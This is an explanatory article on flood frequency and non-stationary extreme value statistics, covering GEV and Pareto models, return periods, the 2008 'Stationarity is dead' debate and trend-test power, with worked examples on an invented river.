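# Non-stationary extreme value analysis: from floods after "stationarity is dead" to AI incidents

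## Flood frequency analysis before 2008

Extreme value analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates the odds of events larger than most or all of those on record. Hydrologists were among its first users. Anyone who builds a bridge, levee or spillway has to choose a flood for it to withstand, and that flood is usually bigger than any the local gauge has measured. Non-stationary extreme value analysis allows the odds to change from year to year, or with a measured condition such as temperature. It existed before 2008, when seven hydrologists argued in *Science* against assuming fixed odds, but the rules US engineers followed did not include it. In principle, the same statistics apply to any record of rare and damaging events, including AI incidents.

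A gauging station records the level of a river. Hydrologists convert level to flow and keep the highest momentary flow from each year, so fifty years of records yield fifty numbers. Engineers use these to estimate the "100-year flood", the flow that the river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any one year. They cannot estimate it by counting, because a fifty-year record contains only half of one such flood on average. Instead, they assume that the yearly peaks are random draws from a distribution with a known formula, estimate the formula's two or three parameters from the record, and find the flow that leaves 1 percent of the probability above it. The record determines the middle of the curve fairly well, but the far end, where the 100-year flood lies, depends largely on the formula.

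### Yearly maxima and threshold exceedances

Keeping the largest value from each block of time, usually a year, is the method of block maxima. The case for one particular family of distributions rests on a property called max-stability, which the lecture slides *Extremes Overview* illustrate with a century of data: its maximum is also the largest of its ten decadal maxima. A distribution that describes maxima over long blocks must therefore keep its form when the blocks get longer, apart from a shift and a stretch. Fisher and Tippett showed in 1928 that only one family does this, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Under it, the probability that a year's peak stays at or below x is

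F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ goes to zero the formula turns into the Gumbel distribution, exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. The theorem concerns maxima of very many independent draws from a single distribution. A year of river flow, with its seasons and its runs of wet days, only approximates that.

Solving for x gives the flow that the river exceeds with probability p in a year:

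x_p = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ) − 1}, or μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − p)] when ξ = 0.

Many hydrologists write the shape parameter with the opposite sign, so a negative shape in their papers means a heavy tail. Shin, Shin and Park (2025) also follow this convention in *Building nonstationary extreme value model using L-moments*.

Block maxima waste data. A wet year may bring three large floods, of which the method keeps one, while a drought year contributes a "flood" that barely wetted the banks. The alternative is to set a high threshold u and keep every peak above it. Two pieces then describe the record: a Poisson process, which sets how many exceedances a year brings, and a distribution for the excess y = x − u. For high thresholds that distribution is the generalized Pareto,

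H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes the exponential, 1 − exp(−y/σ_u), when ξ = 0. The two descriptions fit together. A year's maximum stays below x exactly when none of the exceedances reaches x, and writing out that probability leads back to the GEV formula with the same ξ and with σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ).

*Statistics of extremes in hydrology* (Katz, Parlange and Naveau, 2002) analysed a rain-gauge record from Fort Collins, Colorado, using both annual maxima and all daily amounts above a threshold. The 100 annual maxima gave an estimated shape of 0.174, with a p-value of 0.038 for the test against the Gumbel distribution. The larger set of daily amounts gave nearly the same shape, 0.182, but stronger evidence against the Gumbel distribution, with a p-value close to zero. The threshold method requires the analyst to decide which peaks count as separate events, because two crests from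 one storm are not independent.

### What location, scale and shape do

Suppose a river's yearly peaks follow a Gumbel distribution with location 300 and scale 100 cubic metres per second (m³/s). The peaks cluster around the location and fall below it in 37 percent of years. Raising the location by 50 m³/s would raise every flood, common or rare, by the same amount. The scale sets the spread, so doubling it would double the distance between the location and any rare flood. Since −ln[−ln(0.99)] is 4.60, the 100-year flood is 300 + 4.60 × 100, or about 760 m³/s. In the threshold description of the same river, peaks above 300 m³/s come once a year on average and exceed that level by an average of 100 m³/s.

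The shape parameter has little effect on the size of ordinary floods but largely determines that of rare ones. The flows below, in m³/s, are calculated with the invented river's location and scale, and only the shape differs.

| Shape | 50% yearly chance | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 336 | 502 | 669 | 799 |
| 0 (the invented river) | 337 | 525 | 760 | 991 |
| 0.1 | 337 | 552 | 884 | 1,295 |
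| 0.2 | 338 | 584 | 1,055 | 1,790 |

The four rivers look the same in a typical year. At the 1 percent level, the last river's peak is almost 60 percent higher than the first's, and at the 0.1 percent level it is more than double. A negative shape parameter puts an upper limit on the yearly peak, which is 1,300 m³/s in the first row. A positive shape parameter gives a heavy tail with no upper limit, and if it exceeds 0.5, the variance of the yearly peak is infinite.

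The shape parameter is hard to estimate from a short record, yet it governs extrapolation. The Fort Collins gauge recorded 4.63 inches of rain in a day in July 1997. Using only the years up to 1996, Katz and colleagues estimated a return period for that amount of 50.8 years under the GEV and 562.3 years under the Gumbel, which fixes the shape at zero. Estimates of the shape can also change substantially as a record grows. An earlier analysis of the Potomac River's yearly peaks from 1895 to 1986 put the shape at about 0.42, but Katz and colleagues got 0.191 with the record extended to 2000.

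The Gumbel was nonetheless the usual choice for a long time. Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, argued that it is quite unlikely to fit hydrological extremes and can lead analysts to misjudge the risk. Katz and colleagues report that analysts routinely find heavy tails in streamflow, especially in dry regions. The invented river has a shape parameter of zero to keep the arithmetic short, so its tail is lighter than those of many real rivers.

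### Stationarity and the return period

The analysis so far treats the fifty peaks and next year's peak as draws from one distribution. The assumption that the probability distribution of the yearly peak does not change over time is called stationarity. Emil Gumbel, the statistician the distribution is named after, wrote in 1941 that the data must contain "no systematical change of climate" and no important change in the river basin, and that neither may occur in the years to which the engineer extrapolates.

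Under stationarity, a single number describes the hazard of a given flow. This is the annual exceedance probability, p, the chance that the river exceeds that flow in any given year. The return period, T = 1/p, is the average time between exceedances. If the years are also independent, this time follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The chance of a 100-year flood is then 1 percent every year, including the year after one occurs.

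Builders care about the whole design life, the stated years in which a structure is meant to serve, and the risk over that span follows in three steps, which Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, set out. The chance that a year passes without an exceedance is 1 − 1/T. The chance that N independent years all do so is (1 − 1/T)^N. The chance of at least one exceedance is the remainder:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^N.

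For T = 100 and N = 50 this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5 percent. That is the chance that a flood will exceed the capacity of a culvert sized for the 100-year flood at least once in fifty years, and it is higher than the name suggests to most people. Over a century the chance is 63 percent. To hold the fifty-year risk to 5 percent, engineers must design for a flood with a return period of about 975 years, which on the invented river is 988 m³/s instead of the 760 m³/s of the 100-year flood. Dutch engineers have designed dikes for the 10,000-year level.

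The derivation uses stationarity twice, once to give every year the same p and once to let T represent that p. When the hazard changes over time, neither step holds without modification.

### What fifty years of data can tell

No engineer knows that the invented river has location 300 and scale 100. Someone estimates these from a sample, and another fifty years would have given another estimate. Suppose the engineer correctly assumes a Gumbel distribution and fits it by maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameter values under which the observed record is most probable. For a large sample of n years, the variance of the estimated T-year flood is approximately

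(σ²/n)(1.109 + 0.514y + 0.608y²), with y = −ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)].

With n = 50 and y = 4.60, the standard error is 57 m³/s, so the 95 percent interval around the true value of 760 m³/s is roughly 648 to 872 m³/s.

That interval is only about 15 percent either way, but it covers a wide range of return periods. The river's true return period is about 33 years at 648 m³/s and about 305 years at 872 m³/s. Two competent engineers with equally good fifty-year records could arrive at these two flows and both call them the 100-year flood. Over fifty years, one structure would have a 79 percent chance of a flood exceeding its design flow, and the other a 15 percent chance. Halving the interval takes four times as much data, or 200 years of gauging.

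Even this is optimistic, because the engineer in the example knows the shape. In the table above, an error of 0.1 in the shape moves the 100-year flood down by 91 m³/s or up by 124, as much as the whole sampling error just computed. A worked example in the Interagency Advisory Committee on Water Data's *Guidelines For Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (1982), the US federal manual better known as Bulletin 17B, has a similar spread. For a fifty-year record with a 1 percent flood of 4,150 cubic feet per second, the committee computed one-sided 95 percent limits of 3,270 and 5,700, which together form a 90 percent interval. The formula also treats the skewness of the distribution as known.

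The committee distinguished risk from uncertainty, a distinction that recurs in later disputes about stationarity. In the committee's usage, risk is a property of the river and would remain even if the distribution were known exactly. Uncertainty comes from estimating that distribution with poor or limited data, and can be reduced with better data or statistics.

### Letting a parameter follow a covariate

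Statisticians already had a way to drop the assumption of fixed odds. Take one parameter, most often the location, and make it depend on a covariate, a quantity measured each year:

location in year t = a + b × covariate in year t.

The simplest covariate is the date, which makes b a trend in m³/s per year. If b is zero, the model reduces to the stationary one. The scale can vary too, usually through its logarithm so that it stays positive. Modellers mostly keep the shape constant because, as Shin and colleagues note, it is hard to estimate even as a single number.

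Fitting works as it does for a fixed distribution, with one extra step. Choose trial values of a, b and σ. Compute each year's location from its covariate, and then the probability density that the model assigns to the peak that actually occurred in that year. Add up the logarithms of these densities. For a Gumbel river with peaks x_t and covariate c_t the sum is

Σ [−ln σ − z_t − exp(−z_t)], where z_t = (x_t − a − b·c_t)/σ.

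A computer then varies the trial values to maximize the sum, which is the log-likelihood. To decide whether to keep the covariate, the analyst fits the model again with b held at zero and doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If b is zero, the result exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 percent of large samples.

Katz and colleagues ran this test on rainfall from the wettest day of each January at Chico, California, over 78 years, with mean air pressure off the Pacific coast as the covariate. Letting the location vary with pressure improved the log-likelihood by 8.83. Twice that improvement is 17.7, far more than chance would explain. The fitted location fell by 1.36 mm for each extra millibar. Letting the scale vary as well improved the log-likelihood by only 0.78, and they found little reason to keep it. Rainfall with a long-run return period of ten years had a return period of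 3.7 years at the lowest pressure on record and 23.6 years at the highest.

Time as a covariate gave an equally clear result for the yearly maximum sea level at Fremantle, Western Australia. Katz and colleagues took this example from a standard textbook, Coles's *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (2001). Over 86 years of data between 1897 and 1989, the location parameter rose by 2.3 mm a year, which raised the median yearly maximum from 1.43 to 1.61 metres. The estimated trend hardly changed when Coles added an index of the Southern Oscillation, the swing in Pacific air pressure tied to El Niño.

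The method was in print, with software, several years before 2008, but its advocates knew it had weaknesses. Maximum likelihood behaves erratically in samples of 25 years or fewer. Katz and colleagues cite a simulated 15-year record for which it estimated a shape parameter of 2.48 when the true value was 0.2. Shin and colleagues add that in models with a time trend, a few large values near the end of the record can influence the fit too much. Hydrologists often preferred L-moments, which use weighted averages of the ranked data and do better in small samples, but these do not readily accommodate covariates. The straight line in the formula is also a convenience. Katz and colleagues called it a starting point and left open what form, based on physical reasoning, should replace it.

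### The US standard

US federal agencies had instead settled on the log-Pearson Type III distribution. Benson (1968) recommended it as the base method in a single procedure for gauged sites that all government agencies would adopt, with room for justified departures. The aim was largely consistency, since several agencies shared the management of the same rivers. Successive manuals kept the distribution, and the 2008 article *Flood Frequency Analysis in the United States* dates the last update to March 1982.

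The procedure needs no iterative fitting. The engineer takes the base-10 logarithm of each yearly peak and computes the mean, the standard deviation and the skew coefficient, a measure of lopsidedness that does the work the shape does in the GEV. The flood with a given exceedance probability then follows from

log Q = mean + K × standard deviation,

with K read from a table by skew and probability. In the committee's fifty-year example the mean is 3.00, the standard deviation 0.25 and K 2.4723, which gives a logarithm of 3.618 and hence the 4,150 cubic feet per second.

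A short record gives a poor estimate of skew, so the Interagency Advisory Committee on Water Data had engineers average the station's skew with a regional value from neighbouring gauges or a national map, weighting each in inverse proportion to its mean-square error. At a station skew of 0.2, using the committee's error figures, a ten-year record gets about 38 percent of the weight against the national map and a fifty-year record gets about 72 percent. This was a sensible way to reduce sampling error using data from other sites, and it assumed that the distribution of floods did not change over time.

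The manual's committee assumed that climate does not vary with time, reasoning that major changes take thousands of years. But it warned that watersheds free of human alteration were becoming hard to find, and that small changes such as urban growth or many minor reservoirs could add up over the years without appearing in any station's notes. It recommended using only records from periods of relatively constant conditions. The manual had no procedure for a river that had changed and would go on changing, and it mentioned guides for watersheds altered by cities and reservoirs only as the last item on a list of studies still to do. *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018) has since replaced the manual.

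## The 2008 argument against stationarity

The best-known challenge to this assumption is *Stationarity is dead*, a two-page paper by Milly, Betancourt and colleagues published in *Science* on 1 February 2008. It argued that water managers should no longer use stationarity as their default. Two of the seven authors worked at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government climate-modelling centre, and most of the others were hydrologists. They wrote for planners as much as for scientists. The world was then spending more than $500 billion a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades. In May 2007 the US Senate had rejected an amendment requiring the Army Corps of Engineers, which plans federal dams and levees, to account for climate change using the best available science.

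"Stationarity Is Dead" described stationarity as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within "an unchanging envelope of variability". As long as that holds, a longer gauge record reduces the error in a flood estimate. If the distribution is changing, the extra years may come from a different distribution.

### From altered basins to a warming climate

"Stationarity Is Dead" begins by acknowledging that rivers had never been fully stationary. Dams, channel works, drainage and changes in land use had long altered floods and water supply, but planners had tools to adjust their analyses for these disturbances. They knew what people had built in a basin and could draw on experience from other basins. Climate also varies naturally, partly through slow ocean swings that last for decades. Planners had generally judged this variation small enough to ignore, "justifiably or not", in the paper's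 words.

"Stationarity Is Dead" argued that human-caused warming was altering both the averages and the extremes of rainfall, evaporation and river flow. A warmer atmosphere carries more water vapour, which increases precipitation, and possibly flood risk, in regions where moist air converges. Dry subtropical zones appeared to be spreading towards the poles. Melting glaciers add water to rivers for a while, but the loss of ice and snowpack removes natural storage. Rising seas threaten coastal fresh water. Planners could not expect the old conditions to return, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the oceans warm slowly.

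Engineers' existing tools do not cover changes caused by warming. *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) explains that hydrologists can use other watersheds to check a method for predicting the effects of urban growth, but they have no second Earth on which to test a method for warming. That makes warming harder to handle, though not necessarily larger than other changes at a given site. *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011) cautions that many other sources of non-stationarity may be much greater in magnitude.

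### The evidence from streamflow

The main observational evidence came from an earlier study with the same lead author. Milly, Dunne and Vecchia (2005), in *Global pattern of trends in streamflow and water availability*, tested whether climate models could reproduce where rivers had gained and lost water during the twentieth century. They used 165 basins with 28 to 99 years of records. For each river they took the difference, D, between the average yearly flow in 1971–98 and the average in 1900–70, and divided it by its standard error:

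Z = D / {s √(1/m + 1/n) √[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]}

Here s is the standard deviation of yearly flow, m is the number of years after the break, n is the number before it, and r is the correlation between one year's flow and the next. The last factor allows for persistence, the tendency of wet or dry years to cluster. For example, a river's yearly flow might have a standard deviation of 20 percent of its average, with 31 years of data before the break and 28 after. If the years are independent, the average has to change by about 10 percent to reach a Z of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If r is 0.3, it has to change by about 14 percent.

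The team was mainly interested in the pattern across all the rivers. They computed the same statistic from 35 runs of 12 climate models, using estimates of the century's greenhouse gases, aerosols and sunlight as inputs. Across the 165 basins, the average modelled trends had a correlation of 0.34 with the observed ones. To see how often natural variability alone would match the models this well, the team took 49 stretches, each 99 years long, from simulations with constant pre-industrial conditions and substituted each for the observed record. The resulting correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.33. Since none reached 0.34, the team inferred that external influences on the climate had caused a significant part of the observed change.

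This only weakly supports the statement in the 2008 paper that the global pattern was unlikely to have arisen from unforced variability. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation between basins. The result also depended on the analysts' choices. With the break at 1960 instead of 1970, 12 of the 49 unforced records matched the models better than the real one did. With the break at 1970 but all 21 available models, 6 of 81 did. Milly and colleagues picked the 12 models for their accuracy on average flow, not on trends, and chose 1970 because it was roughly when earlier simulations had begun to show a noticeable change. The external influences included volcanoes and the sun, so the match does not by itself isolate the human contribution.

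The test also works only if the unforced simulations vary as much as the real climate does. *Robust climate attribution of modern floods needs palaeoflood science* argues that modellers may be underestimating natural variability, citing European floods before the twentieth century that were sometimes much larger than today's.

The projections came from the same 12 models. In the 2005 study, almost all runs projected that by about 2050 runoff would increase, typically by 10 to 40 percent, in the far north of America and Eurasia, the La Plata basin and eastern equatorial Africa. They projected that it would decrease, typically by 10 to 30 percent, in southern Europe, the Middle East, southern Africa and the middle latitudes of western North America. The 2008 paper mapped the median change worldwide from these results, under a scenario in which emissions rise until about 2050 and then fall modestly.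 The map colours a country or smaller unit only where at least 8 of the 12 models projected a change in the same direction.

That threshold is fairly lenient. If each model's direction were an independent coin toss, at least 8 of the 12 would agree 39 percent of the time. Colour on the map is therefore weak evidence by itself, and regions where nearly all runs agreed are more convincing. The sizes of the changes are less certain than their directions, because the models' average flows generally ranged from half to double the observed ones. Milly and colleagues claimed only "qualitative validity" for the projections.

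### Evidence about floods

These results concern average yearly flow, but an engineer sizing a culvert needs the upper tail of the distribution. GFDL's web page about the research, *Runoff in a Changing Climate*, explains that the work began with averages because long-term regional runoff depends mostly on large-scale climate patterns, which global models are built to simulate. Local flood risk depends more on storms and on how a basin responds to them, and the models represented both poorly. The IPCC's *Changes in Flood Frequency* also reported that global models could not accurately simulate short, intense, local rain.

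*Stationarity Is Dead: Whither Water Management?* based its argument about extremes partly on geological evidence, citing work by James Knox suggesting that small changes in average climate might produce large changes in extreme floods. In *Sensitivity of Large Upper Mississippi River Floods to Climate Change* (2002), Knox used about 7,000 years of river sediments and found that large floods responded more strongly to modest climate shifts than small, frequent floods did. His record does not imply that warming always brings bigger floods. Large floods often accompanied the start of a warm, dry episode on the upper Mississippi, but floods eventually became smaller if the warmth and drought lasted.

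Milly had also led a search for changes in great floods, published in 2002. His team took 29 basins larger than 200,000 square kilometres and estimated each river's 100-year flood from yearly maxima of monthly flow. The rivers exceeded those levels 21 times in 2,066 station-years of data, and 16 of the 21 floods came after 1953, in the later half of the data. If each flood had been equally likely to fall in either half, 16 or more would fall in the later half 1.3 percent of the time. Outside the tropics, where the team's climate model performed better, 7 of the 8 floods came in the later half. Under the same assumption, the probability of at least 7 doing so is 3.5 percent.

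The team called its finding tentative. Floods with return periods of 2 to 50 years showed no significant increase, and 21 events is a small sample. But failing to detect a trend would have been weak evidence against one, because in four of the study's five simulations of a warming world, a lasting significant trend in great floods outside the tropics appeared only after 2002.

In a further simulation, with carbon dioxide at four times its starting level, the 100-year flood in basins outside the tropics grew by a median of 15 percent. Yet in half of those basins, the yearly chance of exceeding the old 100-year level rose more than eightfold. Rare floods lie in the thin tail of the distribution, so a moderate increase in flood size can make floods above a given level much more frequent. On the invented river of the previous section, making every flood 15 percent bigger would cut the return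 period of the old 100-year flow to about 37 years.

The 2008 paper acknowledged that attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency had been "equivocal". It cited the 2002 search and a study led by Kundzewicz, another of the seven authors. The report behind that study, *Detection of change in world-wide hydrological time series of maximum annual flow* (Kundzewicz, Graczyk and colleagues, 2004), found significant increases in 27 of 195 records of yearly peaks, decreases in 31 and no significant change in 137. Five years after the *Science* article, *Flood risk and climate change* (Kundzewicz, 2013) still reported that it had not been possible to attribute trends in rain-fed flood peaks to human-caused climate change. The 2008 paper's case on floods therefore relied more on physical reasoning and models than on gauge records.

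### Why the authors rejected waiting

"Stationarity Is Dead" called the earlier objections to abandoning stationarity "sensible". It cited the hydrologist Nicholas Matalas's *Note on the Assumption of Hydrologic Stationarity*, published ten years earlier. Matalas accepted that the evidence of hydrological change could not be dismissed, but asked whether it mattered to the operation of reservoirs and levees. He reasoned that designers had always worked from uncertain estimates, so large systems had some slack, and operators could adapt them in an emergency. If the changes of the next few decades stayed within ordinary sampling error, he thought managers could follow "a wait-and-see policy".

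For the invented river, the 95 percent interval for the 100-year flood is more than 200 m³/s wide, so a climate shift of 50 m³/s would be too small to stand out within it. But sampling error remains when the climate changes, so a safety margin that covers one may not cover both, and a steady upward trend uses up more of the margin every year.

Milly and colleagues accepted that allowances for short records had protected planners against small climate changes, but argued that the changes projected over the life of new structures were no longer small. In projections they cited for the American Southwest, 46 of 49 runs from 19 models showed a drier climate in 2021–40 than in 1950–2000. By mid-century, the median fall in precipitation reached about 0.1 millimetres a day, compared with 0.09 during the Dust Bowl drought of 1932–39. Reservoir operators can cope with a temporary drought of that size,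 but in these projections it would be the new average. They also said that some regions had little infrastructure to absorb any change, which limits an argument based on the resilience of large systems.

The remaining objection was that climate projections were not credible. Kundzewicz had co-written one of the papers cited for this objection, in 1997. "Stationarity Is Dead" argued that the 2005 results answered it, because models that could reproduce part of the past pattern of streamflow deserved some weight in planning. This argument is reasonable for average runoff in regions where the models agree, but weaker for a single river's 100-year flood, which the 2005 study did not test.

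### The proposed successor

The paper contains no equations and no worked example of a replacement for stationary models. The authors asked hydrologists to find non-stationary probability models and fit them into a planning framework that the Harvard Water Program had developed by the early 1960s. In that framework, planners choose something like the volume of a reservoir by running long series of historical or simulated flows through each candidate design and comparing the costs, risks and benefits. The simulated flows share the statistical properties of the historical record.

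Under the new proposal, the distribution behind the simulated flows would change over time, and modellers would state how uncertain the change was. They would estimate it from gauge records, paleohydrology (evidence of past flows, such as sediments and tree rings) and several climate models run under several emission scenarios. This requires more information than the covariate models of the previous section, which estimate the covariate's effect from the river's own record.

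On the invented river, the planner would replace the fixed location parameter of 300 m³/s with a set of possible paths. Suppose one climate model implied a steady rise of 50 m³/s over the culvert's fifty years and another implied an equal fall. The chance of at least one flood above 760 m³/s would be about 48 percent under the first and 33 percent under the second, compared with 39.5 percent under stationarity. The planner would then have to choose a culvert size that performed acceptably across that range, or decide how much weight to give each model.

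"Stationarity Is Dead" also called for finer climate simulations of the next 25 to 50 years, because a model with grid cells hundreds of kilometres wide is of little use to a town. It recommended including dams, irrigation and other water use in those models, and training engineers and managers extensively. Above all, it called for keeping gauges in place. Hydrologists who assumed a constant climate had periodically moved gauges to sample more rivers. If the climate is changing, a long unbroken record at one site becomes more valuable, and the paper says models "can never replace" observations.

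### Climate, models and planning

"Stationarity is dead" makes three claims, and different critics later attacked different ones. One is that human-caused warming is changing the distributions of river flows. In 2008, there was better evidence of this for average runoff than for floods.

The argument concludes that hydrologists should model rivers with distributions that vary over time. This does not necessarily follow, because a modeller who cannot predict a change may do better with a stationary model and a wider spread. For this reason, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) argued in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* that change and non-stationarity are different things.

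The claim about planning is that stationarity should no longer be the default assumption in deciding what to build. Kundzewicz used milder language than the paper's title, saying in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *21st century water management* (2008) that the past as a key to the future "has lost much of its value". Matalas, in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (2012), repeated his earlier point that robust water systems can cope with trends their designers did not foresee. A planner might accept the criticism of stationarity and still lack a better method, and in 2015 Milly and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a suitable successor.

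## Looking for trends in short flood records

Milly and colleagues argued largely from physics and models because flood records showed no clear pattern. Either floods had not changed much or the records were too short to show a change. To look for change at a gauge, hydrologists usually run one of two tests on its yearly peaks. The Mann–Kendall test looks for a gradual drift and the Pettitt test for an abrupt shift. Both compare peaks only by rank, so they need no formula for the flood distribution, and a single enormous flood cannot dominate the result.

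### How the two tests work

The Mann–Kendall test takes every pair of years and scores it +1 if the later peak is higher and −1 if it is lower. The sum of the scores is the test statistic, S. A fifty-year record has 1,225 pairs. If the years came in random order, S would average zero, with a variance of

n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18.

For n = 50, that gives a standard deviation of about 120, so S is significant at the 5 percent level if it is above about 235 or below about −235. A significant upward trend requires the later peak to be higher in about 730 of the 1,225 pairs, or 60 percent.

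For the Pettitt test, the analyst picks a possible break after year t and scores only the pairs with one year on each side of it. Nobody knows the date of the break in advance, so the analyst repeats this for every t and keeps the largest total, K, ignoring its sign. Trying so many dates makes a large total more likely by chance, and the usual approximation for the p-value allows for that:

p ≈ 2 exp[−6K²/(n³ + n²)].

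In a fifty-year record, K must reach about 280. A break in the middle gives 625 pairs of peaks, one from each side, and about 72 percent of them must differ in the same direction. A break six years before the end gives only 264 pairs, so the total for that date falls short even if every later peak exceeds every earlier one. The test is therefore poor at detecting recent changes, which matter most to a designer. *Change points in annual peak streamflows* (2019), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), compares eight methods for detecting changes.

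The null hypothesis of both tests is that the peaks are independent draws from one distribution. A significant result is evidence against that whole assumption, which can fail even without a trend. Each test also responds to the kind of change the other is meant to detect. If a new dam lowered the invented river's peaks by 100 m³/s halfway through a fifty-year record, a straight line fitted to the record would fall by 3 m³/s a year. Extending that line would predict a further drop of 150 m³/s over the next fifty years, even though the river had stopped changing.

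### What large surveys of gauges found

Villarini and colleagues (2009), in *On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States*, applied both tests, among others, to 50 stations with at least 100 years of data. They detected no significant trends, as Vogel, Yaindl and Walter (2011) point out in *Nonstationarity*. Change should have been easy to find, because reservoirs regulated many of the basins and land use had changed in all of them. Villarini and colleagues concluded that the end of stationarity was easier to proclaim than to prove from flood peaks.

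Villarini and Smith studied a larger sample of 572 gauges in *Flood peak distributions for the eastern United States*. Where the peaks were non-stationary, they had typically changed abruptly rather than through a slow trend, and the change was often linked to river regulation. Villarini and Smith saw little evidence up to 2009 that human-caused climate change was increasing floods. When a new dam changes a river's flood peaks, an engineer knows the date and cause of the shift, and a trend line would misrepresent both.

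To exclude such local influences, Hirsch and Ryberg (2012), in *Has the magnitude of floods across the USA changed with global CO2 levels?*, chose 200 gauges with 85 to 127 years of record and little or no regulation or urban development. In each of four regions, they related the yearly peaks to the global carbon dioxide concentration. They compared the results with those from artificial records made by a stationary bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen runs of consecutive years. This breaks any link with carbon dioxide but keeps most of the clustering of wet and dry years. Their method also allowed for correlation between gauges.

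Hirsch and Ryberg found no strong evidence in any region that floods grew with carbon dioxide, and floods became significantly smaller in the southwest. The northeast tended towards larger floods, according to an account of the study on Sensors and Systems. Carbon dioxide rose almost continuously over the period, so even a strong relationship could have been due to something else that rose steadily.

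Vogel and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept altered basins in. They accepted any USGS gauge with at least ten yearly peaks and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the peaks:

ln(peak in year t) = a + bt + error.

In this model, every flood, common or rare, grows over Δt years by the same flood magnification factor, M = exp(bΔt). For the Aberjona River outside Boston, where urban areas had grown greatly over seventy years, b was 0.0146, so floods grew by about 16 percent per decade.

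They found upward trends with a p-value below 0.05 at 11 percent of 14,893 unregulated gauges and 11 percent of 4,537 regulated ones. The share was 13 percent among the 1,588 unregulated gauges in a national network of lightly altered basins. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. They declined to call any of the trends statistically significant, because their tests did not account for persistence or the correlation between gauges.

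Vogel and colleagues' most striking result, decadal magnification factors above 2 to 5 in many regions, calls for more caution. They mapped factors only for gauges that passed the test, and a short record passes only if its slope is steep. If the logged peaks vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.6, a ten-year record needs a decadal factor of at least 3.4 to pass, while a fifty-year record needs only 1.1. Some of the largest factors may therefore come from the shortest records. But many of the large factors clustered around Los Angeles, Chicago and the cities of the northeast coast, which suggests that urban growth was part of the cause. Floods that doubled every decade would be 32 times as large after fifty years, and they do not recommend the model for prediction.

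Results from other countries are also mixed. Faulkner, Luxford and Sharkey (2020), in *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, drew on 144 studies and found a general but not universal consensus that British river floods are increasing. Some of the exceptions used historical data going back several centuries. A study of major floods in North America and Europe, described by PreventionWeb, found that trends varied with basin size, region, flood threshold and period.

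The evidence on rainfall is clearer. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cites a global analysis in which extreme precipitation had increased at about two-thirds of stations, significantly more than expected by chance. Heavier rain does not necessarily cause bigger floods, because its effect depends on when it falls. Vogel and colleagues describe earlier work showing that US precipitation had generally increased in autumn, when it mostly raises low flows, but not in spring, when rivers usually peak.

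### The power of a trend test

Few significant trends would indicate little change only if the tests could have detected a change large enough to matter. If the invented river's location parameter rises by 1 m³/s a year, then over fifty years the 100-year flood grows from 760 to 810 m³/s, and the return period of a 760 m³/s flood falls from 100 to about 61 years. The same rise increased the fifty-year risk for the previous section's culvert from 39.5 to about 48 percent.

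An engineer with a fifty-year record fits a straight line to the peaks. Their standard deviation around the trend is 100π/√6, or about 128 m³/s, and the standard error of the fitted slope is

128/√[n(n² − 1)/12].

For n = 50 the standard error is 1.26 m³/s per year, which is larger than the trend itself. The estimated slope is significant at the 5 percent level only if it is steeper than 1.96 standard errors, or 2.46 m³/s per year, in either direction. Under a normal approximation, that happens about 12 percent of the time. This probability of detecting a real change of a given size is the test's statistical power. With 100 years of data, the standard error drops to 0.44 and the power rises to about 61 percent. To reach 80 percent, a common target in experimental design, the engineer would need about 116 years.

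The Mann–Kendall test does slightly better on Gumbel peaks, with a power of roughly 14 percent for a fifty-year record and 68 percent for a hundred-year one, but it would still usually miss a trend that matters for the culvert in fifty years of data. Faulkner and colleagues similarly concluded that climate or land use could already be affecting floods in parts of Britain where nobody will be able to detect it for decades. Slater and colleagues recommend counting events above a threshold, which generally reveals changes better than the size of yearly maxima because it uses more of the data.

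### Persistence and false trends

The calculation assumes independent years. If high years tend to follow high years, a short record can catch the rising part of a natural swing and show a trend where none exists. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, measured how often these false trends appear when the clustering extends over decades, a pattern known as long-term persistence. They described its strength by a number d between 0 and 0.5. At d = 0.35, the correlation is 0.54 between neighbouring years and 0.17 between years half a century apart. In a short-memory process with the same correlation between neighbouring years, the correlation would practically vanish within ten years.

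Cohn and Lins simulated records of 100 to 2,000 years with no trend and applied several trend tests at the 5 percent level. When d was about 0.35, ordinary regression gave a significant trend about half the time. A test that allowed only for correlation from one year to the next still gave false alarms about 25 percent of the time at d = 0.4. Longer records did not solve the problem. Only a test built for long-term persistence, with a further adjustment, came close to the intended 5 percent.

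How far this applies to floods depends on d, which is hard to estimate. Cohn and Lins cite a value of 0.39 for 663 years of Nile flows. For US rivers they cite a typical range of 0.3 to 0.4, which assumes that long-term persistence explains all the correlation in the records. Those records were too short to rule out short-term persistence. The US figures also describe yearly streamflow, and yearly peaks may be less persistent.

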